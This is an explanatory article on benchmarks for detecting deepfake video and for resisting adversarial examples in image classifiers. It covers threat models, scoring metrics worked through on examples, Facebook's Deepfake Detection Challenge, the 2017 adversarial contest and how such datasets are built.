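# Benchmarks for Detecting Fake Video and Resisting Adversarial Examples

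## What do these benchmarks test?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed task with set data, a scoring rule and a test procedure, which researchers use to compare systems. An ordinary recognition benchmark measures how well a model names the object in a photograph or reads a handwritten digit. Two groups of benchmarks measure defence against deliberate deception. One tests whether a system can tell fake video from real, and the other tests whether a system still classifies an image correctly after someone has altered it to cause an error. Organisers run both as public contests or as leaderboards, which publicly rank systems by score.

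### Fake video and the models that detect it

A deepfake is a video, image or audio clip made or altered with machine learning to pass as real. When the word appeared in 2017, it meant only face swapping. *Celeb-DF++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces how it spread to other AI forgeries, including cloned voices. Cropping a clip or correcting its colours does not make it a deepfake. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to media that are made substantially with AI and give a credible false impression of who did what, when or where.

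Fake videos differ in how much of the original footage they keep. A face swap keeps nearly all of it, including the pose, lighting and background, and replaces only the face with someone else's. Face reenactment keeps the person but changes their behaviour by transferring a second person's expressions and movements onto their face. A talking face needs only a sound recording, from which a model generates matching lip movements and sometimes emotional expressions across the whole face. If the voice is also cloned, the victim appears to give a speech they never gave. A fully generated scene contains no original footage, since a text-to-video model makes every frame. *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) groups fakes more coarsely by what the forger manipulates (identity, facial motion or the entire picture), which puts reenactment and talking faces together.

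Face swaps may be detectable because each step in making them can leave traces. Software finds the face in each frame, cuts it out and lines it up in a standard position. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, produces the other person's face with the same expression and orientation. The software then pastes this face back, smooths the edge, matches the colours and compresses the file again. The traces can include slight warping, a seam, compression that differs between face and background, or a face whose shape shifts from one frame to the next. Smoothing, colour matching and recompression hide the obvious traces but sometimes add subtler ones.

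A detector is a model that takes in a video and outputs a score for how likely it is to be fake. Some detectors rely on bodily signs such as abnormal blinking or a disrupted pulse, and some rely on traces of the generation process. Others learn from labelled examples which features separate fake videos from real ones. The score concerns only the origin of the pictures, so a genuine clip with a false caption should get a low score. There are also different kinds of fakes, and Gazis and colleagues attribute many failures outside the laboratory to treating deepfake detection as one uniform problem.

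### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. For images there is a standard formal version. Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ a picture and $y$ its correct label. Then $x + d$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x + d) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|d\| \leq \varepsilon,$$

while a person who looks at $x + d$ would still answer $y$. Here $d$ is the list of changes to the pixel values, $\|d\|$ measures its size, and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the most that the attacker may change. One common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel value. With that measure, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a leaderboard for image classifiers under attack, set $\varepsilon$ at 8/255 for one collection of tiny pictures, which means that no value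 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may move by more than eight steps.

An automated test can't include a human judge, so the bound on $d$ is used in place of the definition's condition about the person. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, state the assumption that a small enough change leaves the true class the same, so the classifier's answer shouldn't change either. This is reasonable for pictures, but the size of the change doesn't matter for malware, since an attacker may rewrite a malicious program as much as they like, as long as it still does its damage.

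Researchers had found adversarial examples against simple spam filters by 2004. Interest grew after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute them, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. Researchers look for adversarial examples partly because criminals could exploit them and partly because random testing is very bad at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, as Carlini and colleagues calculate. An attacker who deliberately searches for a failure may find it quickly, so a system that survives a determined search has passed a harder test than random sampling.

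How hard the test is depends on what the attacker can do. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. The goal may be to cause any error or a particular one, such as getting a classifier to label a malicious program harmless. The permitted change is often limited by a bound $\varepsilon$. Without a threat model, a claim that a system is "robust" means little, because either no experiment could refute it or a trivial one would, such as painting over the whole picture.

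The attacker's knowledge of the model makes the largest practical difference. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and all its internal numbers. Such an attacker can calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the model's error, nudge every pixel in the direction that increases the error, and repeat. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the labels or confidence scores that come back. This is slower but still workable. The attacker can search for an effective change through many small trials, or build a substitute model, attack that one with full knowledge, and try the resulting pictures on the real target. Many actual attackers fall in between and know, say, the model's structure but not its numbers.

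Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A defence that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against one who knows less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

### The parts of a benchmark

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Moritz Hardt reduces benchmarking to a trick in which you split the data in two, let people do anything they like with the training part, and rank their models on the test part. The US defence research agency DARPA made this the norm in the late 1980s, after two decades in which AI researchers had promised far more than they delivered and the agency had no good way to check their claims. In *The Benchmarking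 Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list four components of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset with its split, a metric and a public leaderboard.

Contests usually split the test data again, into a public set and a private set. Entrants get the training data with the correct labels and submit their systems or their answers. The organisers score these on the public set and post the scores on a leaderboard while the contest runs. The private set decides the final ranking. The contest platform Kaggle works this way because, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), an entrant with enough submissions could use the posted scores to work out the hidden labels.

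A private test set here means one whose items entrants never see. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a looser arrangement, also called private, in which entrants have all the test items but not the labels. The stricter arrangement is attractive for fake video because people who had the clips could watch them and label them by eye. The best-known video contest of this general type is the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook launched.

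Benchmarks for adversarial examples also need an attack, which alters each test picture within the limits of the threat model before the classifier receives it. The scoring rule is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried.

A score on a test set is an average over the items in it. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out when that score can be used to predict performance on other items. The test data must be independent of the models, there must be enough of it, and every item must be drawn independently from the same fixed population as the cases that people care about. Even in ordinary image recognition, Hardt reports, accuracies change between similar datasets, though the ranking of the models mostly stays the same.

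### Scoring five videos by hand

Suppose a test set holds three fake videos and two real ones, and a detector gives them these scores.

| Video | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | fake | 0.9 |
| B | fake | 0.7 |
| C | real | 0.6 |
| D | fake | 0.4 |
| E | real | 0.2 |

As Howard explains in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a detector's score need not be a true probability, and to turn it into a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold above which a video counts as fake. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags A, B and C. It is right about A, B and E, so its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 3/5, or 60%. Video C is a false alarm, a real video flagged as fake. It is one of two real videos, so the false alarm rate is 1/2.

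Sixty per cent sounds better than a coin toss. But a useless detector that flags everything also gets 60% here, simply because three of the five videos are fake. Balanced accuracy removes that advantage. It is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real items passed, or, in the wording of scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score*, a function in a software library for machine learning, the average of the recall on each class. The detector catches two fakes of three and passes one real video of two:

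$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{7}{12} \approx 0.58.$$

The detector that flags everything gets $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = 0.5$.

Both measures depend on the threshold. If it is raised to 0.65, the detector flags only A and B, for an accuracy of 80% and a balanced accuracy of 0.83. If it is lowered to 0.3, the detector flags everything but E. Accuracy is again 80%, but balanced accuracy is 0.75 because half of the real videos are now flagged. The better setting depends on whether a missed fake or a false accusation does more harm, which no formula can determine.

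AUC avoids the choice of a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random real video. Three fakes (A, B and D) and two real videos (C and E) make six pairs. A and B score above both real videos, while D scores above E but below C. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 1 means every fake scores above every real video, and guessing gives 0.5.

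AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from high to low. For these five videos, it is a staircase that rises to 2/3 before the first false alarm, stays level until the false alarm rate reaches 1/2, then rises to 1 when the threshold reaches D's score and stays there. The area underneath is $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot 1 = \frac{5}{6}$, which matches the result from counting pairs. *LxCIM* (2025) writes the pair version as $\mathbb{P}[s(X^+) > s(X^-)]$, where $s$ is the score, $X^+$ is a random fake and $X^-$ is a random real item.

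AUC measures ranking, so a detector can have a high AUC and still give bad verdicts at the threshold its users picked. AUC also ignores how rare fakes are. Google's *Classification*, a lesson for programmers, recommends it for comparing models when the dataset is roughly balanced, but video on the internet may be far from balanced. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and passes 90% of real videos has a balanced accuracy of 0.9. If one video in a thousand is fake, then out of 100,000 videos it flags 90 fakes and 9,990 real ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

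### Two defensive tasks with an opponent

Both tasks involve defending against an opponent. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) treats adversarial examples as a game between an attacker and a defender, and the description fits fake video just as well. A forger with a copy of a detector can run drafts through it until one passes. Fakes and attacks change once defenders get good at stopping them, unlike handwritten digits, which don't change shape when a classifier learns to read them. This undermines the condition that test items come from the same fixed population as future cases, because the opponent picks the future cases and has good reason to pick ones that the test set lacks.

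The tasks differ in what the opponent may do. A forger may use any method, including a generator that did not exist when the organisers built the test set, so a detection benchmark can only contain a sample of the fakes known at the time. The attacker in an adversarial-example benchmark must keep changes to the input within $\varepsilon$. This limit defines the set of allowed attacks precisely enough to analyse mathematically, but leaves out attackers who exceed it.

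The two tasks also differ in what makes an answer correct. For an adversarial example, the correct answer is the one a person would give, while a deepfake is fake even if no person can tell. A single file can involve both tasks, since a forger may add a small change $d$ to a fake video so that a detector scores it as real.

Work on either task may count as responsible AI research, meaning work meant to make AI systems safe, secure and socially beneficial. The three adjectives come from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which is about companies. In that paper, a safe system reliably works as intended, and a secure one offers limited scope for misuse or subversion. Resistance to adversarial examples fits both definitions fairly directly. Fake video detection fits less neatly, because a detector limits the harm from a misused generator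 without changing the generator itself. Askell and colleagues nevertheless list joint countermeasures against the misuse of synthetic media among the projects on which rival developers might cooperate, alongside shared datasets for safety research and agreement on particular benchmarks.

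## Why would a benchmark draw researchers toward responsible AI work?

Researchers choose problems partly by how hard it is to start and what they gain by succeeding. A public benchmark makes starting easier by supplying data that a newcomer would otherwise have to collect. It also scores every system, so a funder can see whether this year's systems are better than last year's. People outside well-known laboratories can enter, and those who do well earn a reputation or a prize. These rewards matter most for responsible AI research because the market may pay poorly for such work. For example, a company that sells software for generating video earns little when someone else detects a fake.

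### The common task method

The best evidence that shared tests can move a field comes from speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter accusing speech researchers of relying on glamour and deceit. He complained that they built elaborate systems from which nobody learned anything definite, so the work was "an experience, not an experiment". The letter had a devastating effect, according to Liberman's *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research from 1972. Over the next decade most other American companies and academics worked only on very limited speech problems or stayed out of the field.

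Jelinek's group answered Pierce by running competing algorithms on the same training and test data and scoring them automatically, by a rule fixed in advance. Charles Wayne adopted the idea when he started a speech programme at DARPA in 1986, and he made the research groups compete as well as the algorithms. Many of the researchers complained that the constant testing was like being back in kindergarten. But this "common task method", as Liberman calls it, made it easier to enter the field and gave researchers shared goals. It also showed gradual progress, which justified steady funding for decades before anyone had a commercially successful product. Many small improvements made speech recognition and machine translation usable without any major breakthrough.

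Shared data mattered as much as the scoring. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues recall in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (2022) that the Linguistic Data Consortium began in 1992 because a shortage of shareable data was holding back language technology. Computer vision gained a similar shared resource in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with a yearly contest to classify them. After a neural network won by a wide margin in 2012, much of the field soon switched to neural networks. Kahn observed in *Alarmed By Deepfake Videos, Facebook Creates Contest to Detect Them* (2019) that Facebook's contest for deepfake detectors copied a method that had already sped up progress in computer vision.

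The precedents apply only in part. DARPA's speech benchmarks came with decades of government money, so it is hard to say how much the tests achieved alone. Small gains could also accumulate because the task stayed the same, with no opponent trying to defeat the speech recogniser.

### Safety as a collective action problem

Markets may underpay for AI safety because, as Askell and colleagues argue, the usual incentives to make safe products are weaker for AI. In most industries, customers pay more for safe products, courts award damages when products cause harm, and regulators set minimum standards. With AI, buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and its makers may not know either. Much of the harm also falls on third parties. The victim of a fake video, for example, is usually not a customer of the company that made the generator.

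Competition can weaken the incentives further. If coming first is worth a lot, a company that cuts back on testing gains time, and its rivals then have a reason to cut back too. They may all finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them take care but each expects to do better by taking less. The argument applies only if coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, and Askell and colleagues admit that it may bring none.

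They model the problem as a game between two companies. Let $p$ be the probability, in the first company's view, that the second will take care. The first company's payoff is $a$ if both take care, $b$ if it alone does, $c$ if it alone cuts corners and $d$ if both cut corners. Taking care is then rational when

$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d.$$

Each of the five factors that favour cooperation corresponds to one of the five quantities: high trust (larger $p$), shared upside (larger $a$), low exposure (larger $b$, meaning a smaller loss from being careful alone), low advantage (smaller $c$) and shared downside (smaller $d$).

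Suppose $a = 3$, $b = 0$, $c = 4$ and $d = 1$. The expected payoff is $3p$ from taking care and $3p + 1$ from cutting corners, so the company cuts corners however much it trusts its rival. Now suppose something lowers the payoff for cutting corners alone from 4 to 2. The condition for taking care becomes $3p > p + 1$, so trust now affects the choice, and the company takes care if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

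The paper proposes common benchmarks and joint countermeasures to synthetic media to change those payoffs. Joint work produces safety methods that every company can use, which makes it cheaper for a company to be careful on its own and less profitable to be careless. If the work is public, companies can also see what their rivals are doing. A benchmark could plausibly help with that, because rivals can check a score on a common test more easily than a promise.

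Askell and colleagues suggest rewarding high safety standards with praise and with money from governments or philanthropists. A prize for detecting fake video or resisting adversarial examples would fit that description, though they did not propose one. They write about what companies choose to build and release, while a contest mostly reaches researchers. A contest can make a safety method easy to adopt, but a company racing its competitors may still leave it out.

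### Facebook's contest for detectors

The Deepfake Detection Challenge, which opened to entrants in December 2019, closely fits the conditions of the argument. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, told reporters that researchers had spent two years making deepfakes easier to produce and had put too little effort into detecting them. Kahn reports that Schroepfer said deepfakes were not yet a serious problem on Facebook, so the company had no urgent commercial need for a detector, but he wanted to get ahead of the problem.

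Facebook set aside more than $10 million for awards and grants. Facebook AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019) describes the entrants' dataset of over 100,000 videos, made with paid actors who had agreed to the use of their faces. Researchers had to accept a licence before downloading the data. They could compete without sharing their models, but had to release their work as open source to win a prize.

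More than 2,000 participants submitted over 35,000 models, according to VentureBeat, and the top teams shared $1 million. Schroepfer said that the first entries were about 50% accurate, the first "real ones" about 59% and the winners 82%. He also said that nine months earlier nobody could simply download a good deepfake detector.

The 50% is a poor starting point for measuring progress, because guessing does as well when half of the videos are fake. The rise from 59% to 82% is still large for a contest that lasted a few months, but the 82% comes from the public test set, and accuracy was much lower on the private one. All the winners built on EfficientNet, an existing network design for ordinary image recognition, and the top teams tended to train on images that blended real and fake faces. So the contest mainly got many people to adapt known tools to a neglected problem, which is roughly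 what should happen when a problem becomes easier to start working on.

### The 2017 contest on adversarial examples

Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, ran a contest on resisting adversarial examples at the machine learning conference NIPS in 2017. Researchers who propose a defence usually also choose the attacks to test it with, so a defence that holds may only have faced weak attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that they wanted independent teams working on attacks and defences, each with a reason to win.

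The contest had three tracks. In one, teams wrote programs that altered a picture to make an unknown classifier give any wrong label. In another, the program had to produce a particular wrong label, which is much harder. The third was for classifiers that could withstand both kinds of attack. Attackers could not test pictures on these classifiers, so they had to fool their own models and hope the same pictures would fool others.

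For the final round the organisers collected 5,000 new pictures and kept them secret. They ran every attack on every picture and gave the results to every defence. For each batch of 100 pictures they drew the limit on the change to a pixel value at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps out of 255. If $A$ is the set of attacks, $N$ the number of pictures, $I_k$ a picture and $y_k$ its correct label, a defence $d$ scored

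$$\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. This is the defence's accuracy averaged over all the attacks. After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defence's accuracy against whichever single attack hurt it most.

Teams submitted 107 defences, 91 attacks of the first kind, and 65 of the second. Three of the defences show how far the two measures differ.

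| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against the most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (team TSAIL) | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Best worst case (Rafael Moraes) | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The baseline classifier was already strong, labelling 97.9% of unaltered pictures correctly according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), the paper it came from. The winners, from Tsinghua University, trained a network to estimate the noise an attacker had added and subtract it. They judged a cleaned picture by whether the upper layers of a classifier responded to it as they did to the original, rather than by comparing pixels. Their paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), reports training on 14 kinds of attack.

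On average this worked very well. But the average includes many weak attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works. Against the attack that hurt it most, the winning defence did far worse than the entry in 24th place. Attacks improved too, with the best one fooling the defences 78% of the time, compared with 35% for the organisers' best baseline.

The top two defences later failed against attackers who knew how they worked. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, cut the accuracy of the winners' published method to 0% without changing any pixel value by more than 4/255, the smallest limit in the contest. The second-placed team had relied on randomly resizing and padding each picture, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, also cut that method's accuracy to 0%.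 Both results are consistent with the contest scores, which came from attackers who knew nothing about the defences. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on attacks that transfer between models, still counts the contest as evidence that both methods resisted the transferred attacks of the time.

### What would have happened without the contests?

Neither contest had a control group, so any answer is partly a guess. Entries to the 2017 contest pulled further ahead of the baselines in each round, which shows that the teams improved while it ran, but not that they would otherwise have worked on something else. The subject was already popular. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a single conference had accepted for 2018, and only one of them clearly came from a leading team in the contest. Google's contest probably did little to increase the number of defences.

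The 2017 contest supplied attackers who had no stake in a defence's success, which researchers working alone found hard to arrange. The format also spread to the *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), whose team included Alexey Kurakin, the lead organiser of the 2017 contest.

Facebook's contest probably made more difference, mainly because of the data. Its videos featured more than 3,500 consenting actors and ran to 38 days of footage, according to VentureBeat, and few university groups could have paid for that. The participation figures are weaker evidence because they don't show how many entrants were new to deepfakes, or how many kept working on them after the prizes were awarded.

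### Scores that only track general ability

A safety benchmark directs effort badly if models score higher on it just by being more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how often this happens. They combined language models' results on twelve ordinary tests into one capability score, weighting the tests so that the models' scores differed as much as possible. Then they measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the correlation was 81.2%. A company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher score on such a benchmark as progress on safety, which is what the paper's title means.

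Ren and colleagues compared 63 image classifiers that developers had trained to resist attacks, using accuracy on ImageNet as the measure of capability. Scores on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers to recognize, had a 97.9% correlation with capability, so ImageNet-A added almost nothing to an ordinary accuracy test. The correlation was −41.8% for pictures that an attacker with full knowledge of the model had altered by up to 8/255, which means that models better at ordinary recognition tended to be somewhat worse under attack.

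That answers the objection well for adversarial examples, at least for models of that period. A low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark measures anything useful, as Ren and colleagues point out, but it does mean researchers can't raise the score just by building a better classifier.

They did not test a deepfake benchmark. Since every winner of Facebook's contest used a general image network, advances in ordinary image recognition may well raise detection scores too. A detector that catches more fakes is useful whatever caused the improvement, but a prize is harder to justify if the improvement would have happened without it.

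Ren and colleagues also name public relations as a source of safetywashing. Facebook announced its contest after three years of criticism over disinformation, so it had reason to protect its reputation. That is a reason to be careful with its account of the results, but the motive doesn't affect how well the open-source detectors work.

### What a scoring rule leaves out

Prizes draw effort toward whatever the organisers can score. The 2017 contest, for example, rewarded average accuracy, and the winning entry had terrible worst-case accuracy. With fake video, much of the problem goes unscored. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, research bodies and civil society organisations, oversaw Facebook's contest and drew up lessons from it. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) of those lessons cites a 2019 video that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi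 seem drunk. Someone had merely slowed the footage down, which a deepfake detector is not built to catch.

The Partnership recommends that organisers design scoring rules that are hard to game and that account for fakes being much rarer than real videos. They should also spend some of the prize money on making tools easy to use, and reward detectors that show a non-expert which part of the picture looks wrong. They should repeat the contests often, because the technology changes within months.

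A better scoring rule can change what people build. Had Google ranked defences by their worst case, the 24th entry would have won, and other teams would probably have designed theirs differently. Schroepfer told reporters that a reasonable baseline mattered more at that stage than worrying about adversarial examples. That is fair for a first contest, but it meant that the best-known prize for detecting fake video put off testing whether detectors could withstand forgers who try to evade them. Some needs are also hard to score under any rule, such as making a detector's warning clear to a journalist on deadline.

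### Do published detectors help forgers?

Open publication lets newcomers start from the winners' work, but it also gives forgers a copy of the detector to practise on. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the Partnership's lessons, fact-checkers and small newsrooms can't build their own detectors and need others to share theirs, but adversaries can use shared tools to improve their fakes. The proposed compromise is for developers to publish their papers and give the code to selected groups at once, then release the code to everyone after six to twelve months.

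Facebook struck a different balance. It restricted access to the data at launch, but the prize winners' code was open source. The case for openness is stronger if secrecy protects little. Athalye and Carlini report that, in their experience, defences that fail against a fully informed attacker also tend to fail against a less informed one. They were writing about image classifiers, but the same may hold for fake-video detectors, which are also classifiers.

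Still, secrecy can raise the forger's costs. Schroepfer didn't expect a perfect detector, so his stated aim was to make undetectable deepfakes harder and more expensive to produce. The field changes within a few months, so code released after a delay of six to twelve months may be out of date for both defenders and forgers. A platform can also publish one detector and run another. Facebook planned to use what it learned from the contest to improve its existing detection system, so a forger who had beaten every published model would still face one they could not inspect.

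## How is a fake video detection benchmark built?

To test detectors, a research team has to find real videos, make or collect fakes, and decide how alike the two should be. It then divides the videos between training and testing, degrades some of them the way websites do, and runs the submitted detectors without revealing which videos are fake. The meaning of a high score depends on these choices, and the same detector can be nearly perfect on one benchmark and little better than guessing on another.

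### Real videos

*FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) started with 1,000 real YouTube videos. In early trials, the forgery programs failed or left obvious flaws unless the person nearly faced the camera, so the team checked the clips by hand and dropped those in which something covered the face. This made the fakes look better, but the benchmark hardly tests faces in profile or a hand passing in front of a mouth, which are common in ordinary video.

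Li and colleagues also used YouTube for Celeb-DF++, whose 590 real clips are interviews with 59 celebrities. They chose celebrities because viewers know the faces well enough to notice flaws, and because forgers seem to target famous people most. With so few people, a detector may learn the faces themselves. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, see this risk in all the early datasets. They also object that most people in those datasets never agreed to have their faces altered, which is why Facebook hired actors for its contest.

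### Forgery methods

The fakes in FaceForensics++ come from four programs. Two swap faces and two produce reenactments, and in each pair one program uses conventional computer graphics and the other a neural network. Rössler and colleagues ran all four programs on their real videos, producing 4,000 fakes. They also recorded which pixels each program changed, so that researchers can train models to mark the altered area.

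Five years later, researchers still commonly trained detectors on these four kinds of fake and tested them on other face swaps. Yan, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued in *DF40* that detectors that did well on these tests might fail on current fakes. Older face swaps paste a generated face into the original frame, so a detector can look for the seam. Some newer programs generate the whole picture, including the background, and leave no seam. A detector trained to spot blended faces had an average AUC of only 0.51 on nine forgery methods applied to unfamiliar footage.

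DF40 includes 40 methods: 10 for face swaps, 13 for reenactment, 12 that generate an entire face, and 5 that edit features such as age or hair. Most of the video methods have more than 1,500 clips each, but there are only 50 clips from the commercial service HeyGen and 100 from the popular program DeepFaceLab, because these took much more time and computing to make.

Yan and colleagues applied 31 of the methods to two separate collections of real footage. This let them change the forgery method and the footage one at a time. They trained Xception, an ordinary image-recognition network, on face swaps made from the FaceForensics++ videos, and got these AUCs:

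| Tested on | Same collection of real footage | New collection of real footage |
|---|---|---|
| Face swaps | 0.991 | 0.922 |
| Reenactment | 0.892 | 0.657 |
| Entirely generated faces | 0.810 | 0.642 |

A detector performs worse when either the forgeries or the footage are new, and far worse when both are. A benchmark that pairs new forgeries with old footage, or old forgeries with new footage, will therefore make the detector look more dependable than it is.

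Celeb-DF++ covers fewer methods than DF40 but concentrates on video. It has 53,196 fake videos from 22 methods: eight for face swaps, seven for reenactment and seven for talking faces. Li and colleagues left out generated and edited faces because the programs that make them mostly produce still images and have difficulty keeping faces consistent from frame to frame.

Across 24 detectors trained on FaceForensics++, the average AUC for single frames fell from 0.748 on the original Celeb-DF, which has a single face-swap method, to 0.696 on the new set. The ranking also changed. Forensics Adapter, a detector from 2025, came first on the old set with 0.899 but scored only 0.717 on the new one, slightly less than the plain Xception network that Rössler and colleagues had used in 2019. Several years of apparent progress in detecting face swaps had carried over poorly to other forgeries.

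The number of methods used to make the fakes is a better guide to a dataset's variety than the number of videos. DeeperForensics-1.0, a dataset from 2020, contains 10,000 fake videos, but Dolhansky and colleagues count only 1,000 different ones. The rest are copies with alterations such as changed colours or added noise.

### Matching the real and the fake

Ideally, the videos in a test differ only in whether they are real or fake. If all the fakes showed politicians and all the real clips showed cats, a detector could get a perfect score just by recognizing politicians. Face swaps are easy to match with real videos because each fake keeps the body, room and lighting of a real clip.

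Matched content isn't enough, though. Yan and colleagues trained the Xception network on reenactments and found that it had an AUC of 0.006 on pictures from StyleCLIP, a face-editing program. An AUC near zero means that the network had found a consistent difference between real and fake pictures but applied it in reverse, rating almost every fake as less likely to be fake than almost every real picture.

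The cause was a difference in sharpness. The real videos in the training data had more fine detail than the reenactments, so the network could learn to classify blurry pictures as fake. In the StyleCLIP test, the fakes were sharper than the real pictures. Sharpness was a shortcut, a feature that separates the classes in one dataset but has nothing to do with the task. If the StyleCLIP fakes had also been blurry, the network would have scored very well and nobody would have had a reason to investigate.

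### Dividing the data

Rössler and colleagues used 720 of their videos for training, 140 for tuning and 140 for testing. All three parts contain the same four kinds of fake, so the test measures how well a detector handles new clips made with the same forgery methods it was trained on. A benchmark has to keep whole forgery methods out of the training data to measure generalization, meaning performance on data unlike the training data. DF40 does this with nine of its 40 methods.

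Celeb-DF++ includes a stricter test, in which detectors train on a single face-swap method and are then tested on the other 21 methods. The eight detectors that Li and colleagues retrained for this test had an average AUC of 0.717. The best of them, Effort, scored above 0.9 on all seven unfamiliar face-swap methods, but between 0.58 and 0.84 on talking faces. On a benchmark with only face swaps, Effort would have appeared to have nearly solved the problem.

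### Compression and other damage

Social networks compress videos, which removes the fine detail that contains traces of forgery. Rössler and colleagues therefore released each video in raw, lightly compressed and heavily compressed versions. They compared Xception with 204 people, mostly computer science students, and with an older detector that uses hand-designed statistics of neighbouring pixels.

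| Share of correct answers | Raw | Light compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 99.3% | 95.7% | 81.0% |
| Hand-designed statistics | 97.6% | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| People | 68.7% | 66.6% | 58.7% |

The two detectors perform almost equally well on raw video but differ much more on compressed video. The comparison with people is less convincing because each participant saw single still images for two, four or six seconds, and so could not use movement or look again.

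For the public leaderboard, the team collected another 1,000 videos, altered some of them, and resized and recompressed them all with settings they kept secret. They then picked one difficult frame from each video by hand, so the best-known early benchmark for fake video ranks detectors on still images. The organisers keep the labels on their server and let each entrant submit once every two weeks.

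Xception scored 70.1% on these pictures and flagged almost half of the real ones as fake. By July 2026 the top entry on the Technical University of Munich's *FaceForensics Benchmark* had reached 97.3%, although entrants can also raise their scores over the years by fitting their systems to a leaderboard. The benchmark still uses the same four forgery methods as in 2019.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

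Facebook's contest was much larger and tried to avoid several of these weaknesses. The company filmed 3,426 paid actors indoors and outdoors, without professional lighting or make-up, because a deepfake may target a private person rather than someone in a television studio. The final dataset includes 960 of them. The most common forgery method, an autoencoder, needs a separate model for every pair of faces, and each model takes about a day to train on one graphics processor. Training all the pairs among the first 857 people would have taken almost 1,000 processor-years. Dolhansky and colleagues instead paired people who looked alike, which also produced better fakes. They trained 6,683 models in about 18 processor-years.

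Most of the fakes came from autoencoders because most public deepfakes did at the time. The team added several other methods, including some that produced poor fakes, to represent forgers who make little effort. They cut everything into ten-second clips and made sure no actor appeared in more than one part of the data.

| Part | Clips | Actors | Share fake | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | 486 | 84% | |
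| Public test | 4,000 | 214 | 50% | One more forgery method; about 79% of clips altered |
| Private test | 10,000 | 260 | 50% | Half of the clips from the internet; further alterations |

The alterations included blur, noise, changes of frame rate, and text or shapes drifting across the picture. In the private test, Facebook added dog-face and flower-crown filters from social media. The flower crown was the hardest overlay for the detectors, although it covers only part of the forehead. The dog filter, which hides the nose and mouth, was one of the easier ones. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) also mentions make-up tutorials and paintings among the deliberately difficult videos.

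One alteration was meant to catch detectors that had learned from YouTube, which was against the rules. Facebook put the logos of YouTube channels known for deepfakes on real videos only, so a detector that had learned to associate those logos with fakes would flag real videos as fake.

Entrants saw neither test set. They submitted their models, and Facebook ran each final entry on all 10,000 private clips, using one graphics processor and a limit of 90 hours, or about 32 seconds per clip. Facebook's own researchers also entered, though they were not eligible for a prize. Technical problems in the final run kept their model off the final leaderboard.

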